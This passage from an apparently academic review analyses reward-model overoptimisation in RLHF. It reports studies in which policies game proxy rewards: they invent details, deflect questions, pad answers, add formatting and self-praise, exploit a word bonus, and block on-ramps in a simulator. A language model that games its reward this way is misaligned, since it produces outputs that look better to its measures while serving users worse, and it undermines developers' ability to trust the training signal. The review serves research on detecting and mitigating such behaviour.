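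Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. For each pairing of their ten reward models, they optimised one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, then divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's. This ratio had a correlation with accuracy of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so accuracy explains about 57% of the variation in the first case and 41% in the second. Under PPO, results on mathematics prompts correlated more strongly with accuracy on safety pairs (0.31) than with accuracy on mathematics pairs (0.15).

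These conditions probably favoured accuracy, because the ten reward models differed in their share of flipped labels, and random flips mostly shrink the rewards for all qualities together. Reward models trained on different kinds of data would also differ in which qualities they reward.

One result fits the geometry less well. If the mix of test responses matters, testing a reward model on responses from the policy's own starting model should improve the forecast. The rank correlation rose slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell under best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs matched one of the best responses with a middling one. That makes sense if training soon moves the policy toward responses that its starting model rarely writes.

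### From prices to behaviour

Even a complete and accurate list of how much a reward model rewards each feature wouldn't show how training will change a policy, because a highly rewarded feature that hardly varies among the policy's answers will barely change at first.

In a best-of-64 test by Fein and colleagues, the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same everyday prompt was only 0.10 in absolute value. If both are normally distributed, choosing the highest-reward answer of 64 shifts length by about 0.23 standard deviations. On mathematics questions, removing the length direction cut the correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of selected answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Padding that nearly triples an answer's length can expose a clear bias, but a model's own answers to one question probably differ much less in length, so the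 bias has less effect on which answer is selected.

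## Training runs that vary optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the easiest quantity in RLHF to vary, because a developer can draw more samples, train for longer or weaken the KL penalty without changing the reward model. But multitask incentive theory and Goodhart's law both predict that proxy reward will diverge from true quality as pressure rises. Such runs can therefore distinguish the two theories only if the exact shape of the curve fits one and not the other.

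### The gold-reward experiments

Later studies have largely copied the set-up of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

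Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, where the divergence reaches 10 nats.

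Larger proxies delayed the fall in gold reward. Under reinforcement learning, $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, while $a$ hardly changed. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the formula then gives nearly the same gold reward at one nat for proxies of every size, and the curves separate only later. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't hold right at the start, because its slope there is infinite. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times was not as good as having four times as many.

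Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This seems to contradict the Qwen and Llama experiment, where equally accurate reward models produced opposite faults. But Gao and colleagues' proxies all learnt from the same gold labels and had the same architecture, so they may well have rewarded similar qualities. A single gold score also couldn't have shown whether two policies had lost the same amount in different ways.

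Changing the weight of the KL penalty affected how far the policy moved along the curve but not the curve itself, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward. Comparisons at equal KL divergence are therefore safest when the runs use the same method.

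### What a constant covariance implies

If gold reward and proxy reward are jointly normal, the square-root formula makes the change in gold reward a straight line in $d$ with no downturn. Its slope is $\sqrt2$ times the correlation between the two rewards times the gold reward's standard deviation. Best-of-n stays close to this line, achieving 91% of the formula's gain with two samples and 96% with 60,000. The constant $a$ in the best-of-n curve can therefore represent the starting covariance, but something has to change before the gold reward can fall.

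In the KL version of the multitask model, that something is the covariance between gold reward and proxy reward among the policy's current responses, which turns negative in the earlier example where length first helps and then hurts. With $s = 1/\beta$, quality there changes by $s - s^2/4$ and the KL divergence is $s^2/2$, so $s = \sqrt2\,d$ and the change in quality is

$$d\left(\sqrt2 - \tfrac12 d\right).$$

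This is exactly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with $a = \sqrt2$ and $b = \tfrac12$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart. In this example, extremal Goodhart and multitask incentive theory predict the same curve, so the downturn isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the curve. It models every response as having one quality, drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can then gain more than

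$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller quantity, this is the square-root formula with a perfect correlation. After that the limit on the gain stops rising, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a better choice. More data raises it slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

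The downturn also appears in recent models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better of two drafts. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings on the Elo scale. With a trained four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the policy's rating was 542 at that step, although this judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60.0% of human-written pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained one.

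Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than those that reasoned, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against them reached higher peak scores from the gold judge. Regressional Goodhart predicts lower peaks for less accurate judges. The multitask model allows the result, but Raychev and colleagues did not measure which qualities each judge rewards. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a smaller check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

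### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

A reward model looks trustworthy because its scores correlate with the true reward on ordinary responses. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave like human drivers. A policy trained on average speed learnt to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so this behaviour had almost no influence on the original correlation.

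The size of the danger follows from a short calculation. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training changes the probability of a response. The change in the average of any quality $q$ is then the covariance of $q$ with $w$ among the reference policy's responses. The variance of $w$ is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big],$$

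so no quality can change by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its standard deviations.

Now suppose that proxy and true reward have correlation $\rho$ and that training raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward, in its own standard deviations, changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This guarantees an improvement only if $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. For a KL-optimal policy and a normally distributed proxy reward, $g = s\sigma_r$ and $\chi^2 = e^{g^2}-1$, which gives the following requirements.

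| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | $\chi^2$ | Correlation needed to guarantee an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 6.4 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 54 | 0.96 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 8,100 | 0.9994 |

If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, any positive correlation would be enough. The guarantee requires a much higher correlation because it must hold for every true reward with that correlation to the proxy, including one that differs from the proxy mainly on responses that are rare before training and common after it.

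Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in place of the KL penalty. Let $w$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL penalty grows only in proportion to $\log w$, so it does little to stop a policy from producing some responses that the reference policy would almost never write. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster. Among policies with a given, small $\chi^2$, the one with the highest proxy reward has $w = 1 + c\,(\tilde r - \bar r)$, where $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward, $\bar r$ its average under the reference policy and $c$ a constant. Every quality then changes by $c$ times its original covariance with the proxy, so the true reward rises whenever its original correlation with the proxy is positive. This holds only until $w$ reaches zero for the response with the lowest proxy reward.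 If that response scores three standard deviations below average, $w$ reaches zero when the average proxy reward has risen by a third of a standard deviation.

In their RLHF runs, training without a penalty cut the gold reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs with each penalty at its best strength, which a developer couldn't have identified without a gold reward. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs (0.27), so the clearer advantage of chi-squared is its consistency (a spread of 0.07). The researchers didn't train on the gold reward for comparison because they found that a policy could exploit that too.

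Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy directly against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is

$$\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The new bound becomes positive at the same point as the earlier one but is otherwise tighter. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $g = 0.8$, it guarantees a gain of 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.25. Across five environments, policies trained for the worst case had, as expected, better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

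A variant by Liu and colleagues assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and identifies the weights that would do the most damage. This is closer to the multitask model because a developer can see which feature's neglect by the policy poses the greatest risk.

### Random rewards as a control

A change during training is evidence about incentives only if it would not have happened without them. An experimenter can check this by assigning each reward with a coin toss. Reward is then independent of every quality of the response, so the KL-optimal policy is the reference policy and the multitask model predicts no systematic change. Goodhart's law doesn't predict one either, because a coin toss isn't a proxy for anything.

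In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on mathematics problems, where a program normally checks the final answer. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Training on random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

What changed was partly the style of reasoning. The Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any, and random rewards eventually raised this to 95.6%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, the shift toward code would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. (This assumes that the model would have done equally well with code on the questions it had answered without it.)

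Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a feature of the GRPO algorithm that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. A 20% limit lets a word's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Repeated updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, the gain did not appear within 650 steps, though performance in runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. A constant reward changed nothing because it produces no updates.

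Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later disputed this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words in such runs, and that the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. But their formal model doesn't explain an improvement, because in it random marking removes, on average, all the credit that correct answers would have received, at any level of accuracy. The formal model does explain why stronger models' scores fluctuate less.

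The Qwen model's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Chen and colleagues answer that a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger one also gained from random rewards, but they report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher, so the result is inconclusive. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, because those scores don't match official or standardised evaluations. An understated starting score would make any training look more effective.

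*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two starting models can change by different amounts when they train on identical responses and identical random rewards. If so, contamination can't be the full explanation. This matters for tests of the multitask model because a rise in an unrewarded quality may come from the algorithm rather than from that quality's covariance with reward. An experimenter can estimate the algorithm's contribution by repeating the run with random rewards, using several seeds.

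### Why the gold score is not enough

In the random-reward study, Shao and colleagues also recorded how often each model used code, as well as how often it was right. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it used code (39.9%, against 61.5% without it), and the same opening lowered its accuracy by 19.4 points. Rewarding the word "python" in training also improved the mathematics models but not the others. For both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the association between code use and accuracy before the intervention had the same sign as the effect of forcing code use, as the covariance prediction would suggest. The comparison is imperfect because the associations are across questions, and a model may choose code for the easier ones.

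A gold reward alone isn't enough even for this kind of comparison. Suppose it is the sum of accuracy and clarity, each with a standard deviation of 1. In one run, accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy reward and clarity a correlation of −0.1. In another, these correlations are swapped. At 0.5 nats, the gold reward has risen by 0.4 in both runs, but accuracy has improved in the first and fallen in the second. Unlike the generic form of Goodhart's law, the multitask model predicts which run will improve accuracy.

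Separate scores would also show when each quality peaks. For example, accuracy might peak after one nat and clarity after eight. Gao and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues, and Raychev and colleagues all measure true quality with a single gold score, and a peak in that score could come from many combinations of gains and losses across qualities.

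## Training runs that vary what is rewarded

Testing the prediction about what is rewarded requires at least two reward models that are equally accurate but reward different things, and language models trained against each under the same pressure. The study with the fictional Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act comes closest. Wang, Du and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (about a billion each), on the same conversations and had each write two responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Two gold reward models with eight billion parameters scored the responses, and the average of their scores served as true quality. The researchers then used the resulting preference pairs to train new reward models built on each of the three families.

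The Qwen-based reward model was more accurate than the Llama-based one when both were trained on 20,000 pairs (86.6% against 79.7%). The researchers therefore trained another Qwen-based reward model on only 3,000 pairs, which made it about as accurate (79.8%) as the Llama-based one. They then trained the Qwen and Llama language models against each of these two matched reward models, with three runs for each of the four combinations. They used the same $\beta$ throughout and rescaled the rewards to a common standard deviation, so optimisation pressure was also the same. They used OLMo only in best-of-n.

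| Language model | Reward model | Invents details about fictions | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Unbacked share of reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | 83% | 10% | – |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 97% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 17% | 67% | 43% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | 95% | 21% | – |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 100% | 10% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 30% | 98% | 66% |

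The last column shows the share of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward, with both measured in standard deviations. A share of 41% means that gold reward rose by 0.59 for each unit that proxy reward rose. Wang, Du and colleagues call the unmatched part "rent", the economists' word for income that somebody gets without producing anything of equal value.

The unbacked share depended mostly on the language model. Switching the reward model changed that share by only two to five percentage points, but it changed the type of fault from invention to refusal to answer. The generic form of Goodhart's law describes only the gap between proxy and true quality, and a developer who tracked only that gap would have seen almost no difference between the two reward models.

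Regressional Goodhart predicts the size of the gap somewhat better. Both reward models correlate with gold reward at about 0.71, so roughly 29% of any gain in reward-model score should not be matched by a gain in gold reward. Under best-of-n at 4 nats, the unmatched share was between 24% and 37% across the four combinations. Reinforcement learning went well past 4 nats and ended with larger unmatched shares, though gold reward mostly levelled off instead of falling and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

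Under the same pressure, the Llama language models ended 179 and 261 nats from their starting point and the Qwen ones 112 and 119. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two groups of Qwen language models, which invented details in 97% and 17% of cases at nearly the same divergence. The three runs per combination varied only the policy's training and used a single reward model from each family. The runs show that these two reward models led to opposite faults, but another Qwen-based reward model might not encourage inventing details.

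### When the researchers measured the prices

Forecasting the effect of training requires measuring beforehand how much higher the reward model scores one behavior than another. Wang, Du and colleagues made one such measurement. Before RL, they asked the language models questions about 300 fictions and compared the rewards for responses that invented details with the rewards for responses that admitted uncertainty. The Qwen-based reward model scored inventions 0.46 standard deviations higher when the Qwen language model wrote the responses and 0.73 higher when the Llama one did. Gold reward for inventions was 0.80 to 1.12 lower. Training against this reward model should therefore increase invention, and it did, though there was little room left for an increase.

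The results for the Llama-based reward model are harder to explain. Before RL, it gave inventions no extra reward in the Qwen language model's responses and 0.56 extra in the Llama language model's. These figures would lead one to expect no change in the Qwen model and more invention in the Llama model. Instead, invention fell from 83% to 17% in the Qwen model and from 95% to 30% in the Llama model. The reward model showed a preference against invention, of 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations, only when the researchers scored responses from the Qwen language models after training.

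Measuring the reward for a behavior after the policies were trained isn't circular in itself, because the reward model had not changed and would have given the same text the same score at any time. But the researchers knew to look for a preference for deflection because the trained policies deflected, and somebody with only the earlier measurements would have made the wrong forecast. The researchers had also fixed their questions and AI judge in advance, but they separated "no answer" from "wrong answer" only after seeing the first results, and they label that analysis exploratory.

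The early measurements may have been poor. The Llama language model invented details in 95% of cases, which left at most about 15 responses without invented details for comparison. Each response also answered a different question, so the supposed reward penalty for inventing details includes any difference in reward between, say, questions about towns and questions about novels. As with correlations, only comparisons between answers to the same question show what training rewards.

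Training probably also changed what the language model did when it didn't invent an answer. Before training, it tended to admit that it couldn't verify the item. After training against the Llama-based reward model, it tended to deflect by explaining how to look the item up. Suppose this reward model scores an admission at 0, an invention at 0.5 and a helpful-looking deflection at 1. Invention would then earn 0.5 more than the usual alternative before training and 0.5 less afterwards, even though the reward model stayed the same. This would reconcile the result with the price prediction, but the study does not establish it. A test would be to write all three kinds of answer to the same questions and score them with both reward models.

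### Sycophancy

In a second set of questions, the user sometimes suggested a wrong answer. When a language model adopted it, the proxy reward was within about 0.2 standard deviations of what other responses earned, while the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Both reward models thus greatly overrated sycophantic answers without giving them a consistent advantage over honest ones. Training hardly affected sycophancy. Among responses that committed to either the right or the wrong answer, the effect of a user's suggestion stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level. (Llama language models trained against the Llama-based reward model committed so rarely that their figure is very uncertain.)

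Training moves a policy toward answers with higher reward, regardless of how far that reward exceeds their quality. If an honest and a sycophantic answer to the same question have the same reward, the KL-optimal policy keeps their original odds, however much worse the sycophantic one is. On a loose reading, Goodhart's law instead predicts that policies move toward whatever the proxy overrates, so sycophancy should have grown. Wang, Du and colleagues also distinguish a higher reward from a wider gap between reward and quality. They conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favours agreement, but they did not train against one.

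The result counts against the loose reading, but regressional Goodhart also predicts it, because a quality that doesn't covary with reward shouldn't change. Both accounts fit the result less neatly than it seems, though. At the $\beta$ of 0.005 in these runs, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, at the KL optimum. Even the small differences measured would have made sycophancy either universal or absent there, so training evidently stopped far short of the optimum. The training prompts may also have included few users who made a mistaken suggestion, which would have given RL little chance to strengthen or weaken the model's response to such suggestions.

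### Formatting, length and the length penalty

The researchers also looked for surface features that earned unbacked reward. They wrote eight programs that each removed one feature from a response, such as formatting or a closing summary, and scored what was left. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain when Qwen language models were trained against the Qwen-based reward model, but 8% when Llama language models were. Under the Llama-based reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources for about 5%.

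These differences between reward models fit the prediction about how strongly each behavior is rewarded. The difference between 35% and 8% arose under a single reward model, where the rewards were the same, so the language models must have differed in how easily they could earn reward through formatting. The multitask model represents that difference in the cost function.

The programs barely changed response length, so the researchers estimated how much length contributed to unbacked reward by comparing runs. At the same prompt and training step, the three runs of a combination produced responses of different lengths, and the longer ones tended to have more unbacked reward.

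| Language model | Reward model | Tokens before and after RL | Change in gold reward with length | Share of unbacked gain associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 224 to 420 | +0.06 | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 218 to 847 | +0.05 | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 224 to 308 | −0.05 | 14% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 218 to 553 | −0.07 | 22% |

(The fourth column gives the change in standard deviations for each unit of log length, which corresponds to making an answer about 2.7 times as long.)

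Longer answers were slightly better from the Qwen models and slightly worse from the Llama models. Wang, Du and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models elaborated and the Llama models padded. In responses from before RL, proxy and gold reward rose with length at almost the same rate, so a developer checking at that stage would not have found that the proxy over-rewarded length. The shares in the table are correlational and overlap with formatting. Length and the eight features together account for at most half of the unbacked gain.

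The length penalty comes closest to testing the study's muting prediction. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length while training Qwen language models against the Qwen-based reward model, keeping $\beta$ fixed. With the penalty, average length at the end of training was 152 tokens instead of 424, and gold reward was 1.27 instead of 1.67. The trained policy beat the starting policy in 60.4% of an AI judge's comparisons, down from 66.6%. Since longer answers were slightly better in this combination, the multitask model predicts that quality falls when length earns less, which matches the direction of these results.

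Gold reward fell by 0.40 as answers shortened from 424 to 152 tokens, whereas at 0.06 per unit of log length the expected fall was about 0.06. One likely reason is that the penalty did more than remove the reward for length. The researchers had chosen its strength in 150-step runs, where answers kept nearly their original length, but over 600 steps it pushed them well below that. The reward model also rewards most of what makes up overall quality, so overall quality doesn't count as an unrewarded quality. A proper test of muting would track something the reward model barely rewards, such as factual accuracy, and would reduce the reward for length in smaller steps.

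### Rare fines and frequent checks

The researchers also studied noise in the reward as a whole. During training, they checked randomly chosen responses, replacing each one's proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They varied the chance of a check and the size of the fine together, so that the expected fine stayed the same. The third column of the next table is calculated for a response overrated by one standard deviation more than the tolerance.

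| Chance of a check | Fine per unit over the tolerance | Standard deviation of the fine | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 7.0 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 4.4 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.0 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the chance of a check, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5.

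As in Holmström and Milgrom's model, luck of this kind shouldn't change behaviour, because the ideal policy depends only on the average fine. But training works from small samples. The algorithm compares each response with seven others to the same prompt, so a rare, enormous fine can make one response dominate the update. The most negative comparison was −28.7 with checks on 2% of responses and −7.5 with checks on 20%, against −1.3 without any. Noise thus weakened the incentive much as risk aversion would, but through a mechanism that neither half of the multitask model contains. The multitask model's prediction about noise instead concerns how precisely a reward model measures one quality compared with another.

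More frequent checks also put more gold reward into training, which could have raised the win rate by itself. To test this, the researchers checked 5% of responses without fines, and the win rate was 68.0%, 1.4 points higher than without checks. They conclude that the fines caused most of the improvement. That holds for the increase from 2% to 5% of responses checked. But if the benefit of gold reward grew in proportion to the number of checks, it would reach 5.6 points at 20%, more than the whole improvement there, so the comparison between 5% and 20% is weaker evidence for the effect of the fines.

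### Larger models, gold rewards and the theory behind the study

Larger policies than these may find other ways to earn reward. As a partial check, Wang, Du and colleagues examined public models with seven or eight billion parameters from three series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, in the stage that trained the models directly on preference pairs. It stayed flat in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify. This timing fits what multitask theory predicts, since formatting grew only when the training signal could favour it. But nobody measured how strongly the preference pairs favoured formatting, and a Goodhart account that includes the known preference for lists would predict the same result.

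The study also uses models to measure true quality. The two gold rewards correlate at 0.925, and two judges from an unrelated family, Gemma, agreed with their average on about 86% of test pairs. That agreement is good, but it can break down under optimisation. When the researchers trained Qwen language models on the lower of the two reward models' scores, gold reward ended at 1.78, higher than with the Qwen-based reward model alone, while the judges' win rate fell from 66.6% to 61.4%. There were only two such runs, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is not, either the gold reward or the judges' win rate mismeasures the change.

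The hypotheses also come from a different branch of economics, the theory of how firms respond to regulators. One hypothesis was that a language model would more easily exploit a reward model from its own family, as a firm might exploit a regulator who used to work in the industry. Reward models did overrate their own family's responses, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but optimisation produced about the same unbacked share whether or not the families matched. Multitask theory easily explains this, because a bonus that every response earns works like a base wage.

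The researchers were not testing multitask theory, so they did not measure before training which qualities were substitutes, or raise the reward for each of two qualities in turn. The study therefore supports the prediction about reward changes, with the reservation about timing, but provides little evidence about symmetry.

### Rewards built from known features

An experimenter who writes the reward already knows how much it gives for each feature of a response and doesn't have to measure this. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four such rewards. The first was the number of words divided by 100. The second multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and the third multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the question. The fourth was the same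 as the third for open-ended questions, but for questions with a definite answer it replaced length with similarity to a reference answer. A reward model with 34 billion parameters supplied the gold score.

| Reward | Tokens | Repetition | Relevant sentences | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | – |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | Rises, then falls steeply |
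| Length × variety | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | Rises, then falls less |
| Length × variety × relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | Rises |
| Reward by type of question | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | Rises |

As expected, the reward for length produced long answers. Relevance fell by 9.4 percentage points under the first reward but by only 4.3 under the second, although neither rewarded relevance. Changing how one quality was rewarded therefore affected another that was not rewarded, which is the kind of effect the muting prediction describes.

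It isn't a test of that prediction, though, partly because Kim and Seo did not measure beforehand how relevance varied with length and repetition. Multiplying the features also changes two incentives at once, because it penalizes repetition and lowers the reward for length. Under the first reward, every extra word adds 0.01. Under the second, if a third of the sequences are repeats, a word that leaves that share unchanged adds only about 0.0067. Either change could explain the gain in relevance. Adding the features with separate weights would let an experimenter change one incentive without the other.

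Kim and Seo also report how accurately each reward ranks the pairs in RewardBench. The length reward ranks 52.2% correctly and the third reward 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. Yet the gold score kept rising only under the third reward, the opposite of what one would predict from overall accuracy. On the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs, which resemble the training prompts more closely, the third reward is more accurate (83.5% against 77.7%).

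In a second set of runs, Kim and Seo trained a policy directly on the gold reward model. Its win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 23.2% to 44.0%, but its score on a collection of standard language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. The policy trained on the fourth reward kept the original 34.9. Any quality that helps with those tasks but doesn't affect the gold reward model's scores could therefore decline undetected by the gold score.

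### Composite rewards

Developers often add several reward models together, one for each aspect of quality, and have to decide how to weight them. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied how two such components interact. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity as a stand-in for true quality.

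When they trained on either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's level at that peak its "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to the scores from all these runs. The surface peaked at different levels of the two components than the single-component runs had, which they attribute to correlation between the components.

The KL version of the multitask model shows how correlation could do this. Suppose that true quality depends on two qualities, $a$ and $b$, through

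$$a - \tfrac14 a^2 + b - \tfrac14 b^2,$$

so that the best level of each is 2. Let both have mean 0, a standard deviation of 1 and correlation $c$ among the reference policy's responses, and let them be jointly normal. If a developer rewards only $a$, each unit of $a$ brings $c$ units of $b$ with it, and true quality peaks at

$$a = \frac{2(1+c)}{1+c^2}.$$

The peak is at 2 with no correlation, 2.4 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.8 with a correlation of −0.5. A developer who found the stopping point for $a$ by rewarding $a$ alone would choose the wrong target for a run that rewards both.

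This bears on the covariance prediction because the explanation depends on unrewarded qualities moving with rewarded ones. The evidence is limited, since the researchers did not vary the correlation. The highest point of the surface could also have shifted because the two components jointly affect the evaluation score, even if they are uncorrelated.

Moskovitz and colleagues propose setting a target for each reward component and adjusting its weight during training. In one version, the weight drops to zero once the component reaches its target. They warn that the component may still keep rising as training continues on the others. That would be a cross effect of the kind multitask theory describes, in which a quality increases even though it is no longer rewarded.

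### One reward model, two kinds of policy

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) kept the reward model the same and changed the policy, whereas the experiments so far changed the reward. They trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model: a thinking version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and one that answers at once. Both learnt from the same example answers before RL, and the reward model scored only the final answer. The table shows how much four features increased during RL.

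| Feature | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that end by inviting another request | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Response length grew equally in both models, but the non-thinking model added twice as many bullet points and the thinking model praised its own answers more. The reward model can't explain this difference, since both policies were trained with the same one, and neither can the generic form of Goodhart's law. The multitask model allows for it, because the same qualities may vary differently among the two policies' responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from policy-gradient theory, in which the effect of a reward error depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm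 as well as on the reward.

The result is consistent with the covariance prediction but does not test it, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not report how strongly each feature varied with reward in the two models' answers before RL. The prediction would have passed a test if they had found that, among answers to the same prompt, self-praise went with higher reward more often for the thinking model than for the other model.

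A second experiment fits less well. The researchers added half a standard deviation of reward to every answer that contained the word "absolutely".

| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

For a rare word, the covariance due to the bonus is roughly proportional to how often the word appears. The non-thinking model used the word three times as often at the start, so it should have exploited the bonus sooner, unless its answers containing the word were much worse. But the thinking model was far ahead by step 40. Perhaps a small change in the reasoning is enough to put the word into nearly every answer, which would make the behaviour easier to learn than its initial frequency suggests. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva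 found that the onset of cheating on programming tasks varied even between runs with identical settings.

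## Longer responses after RLHF as a test case

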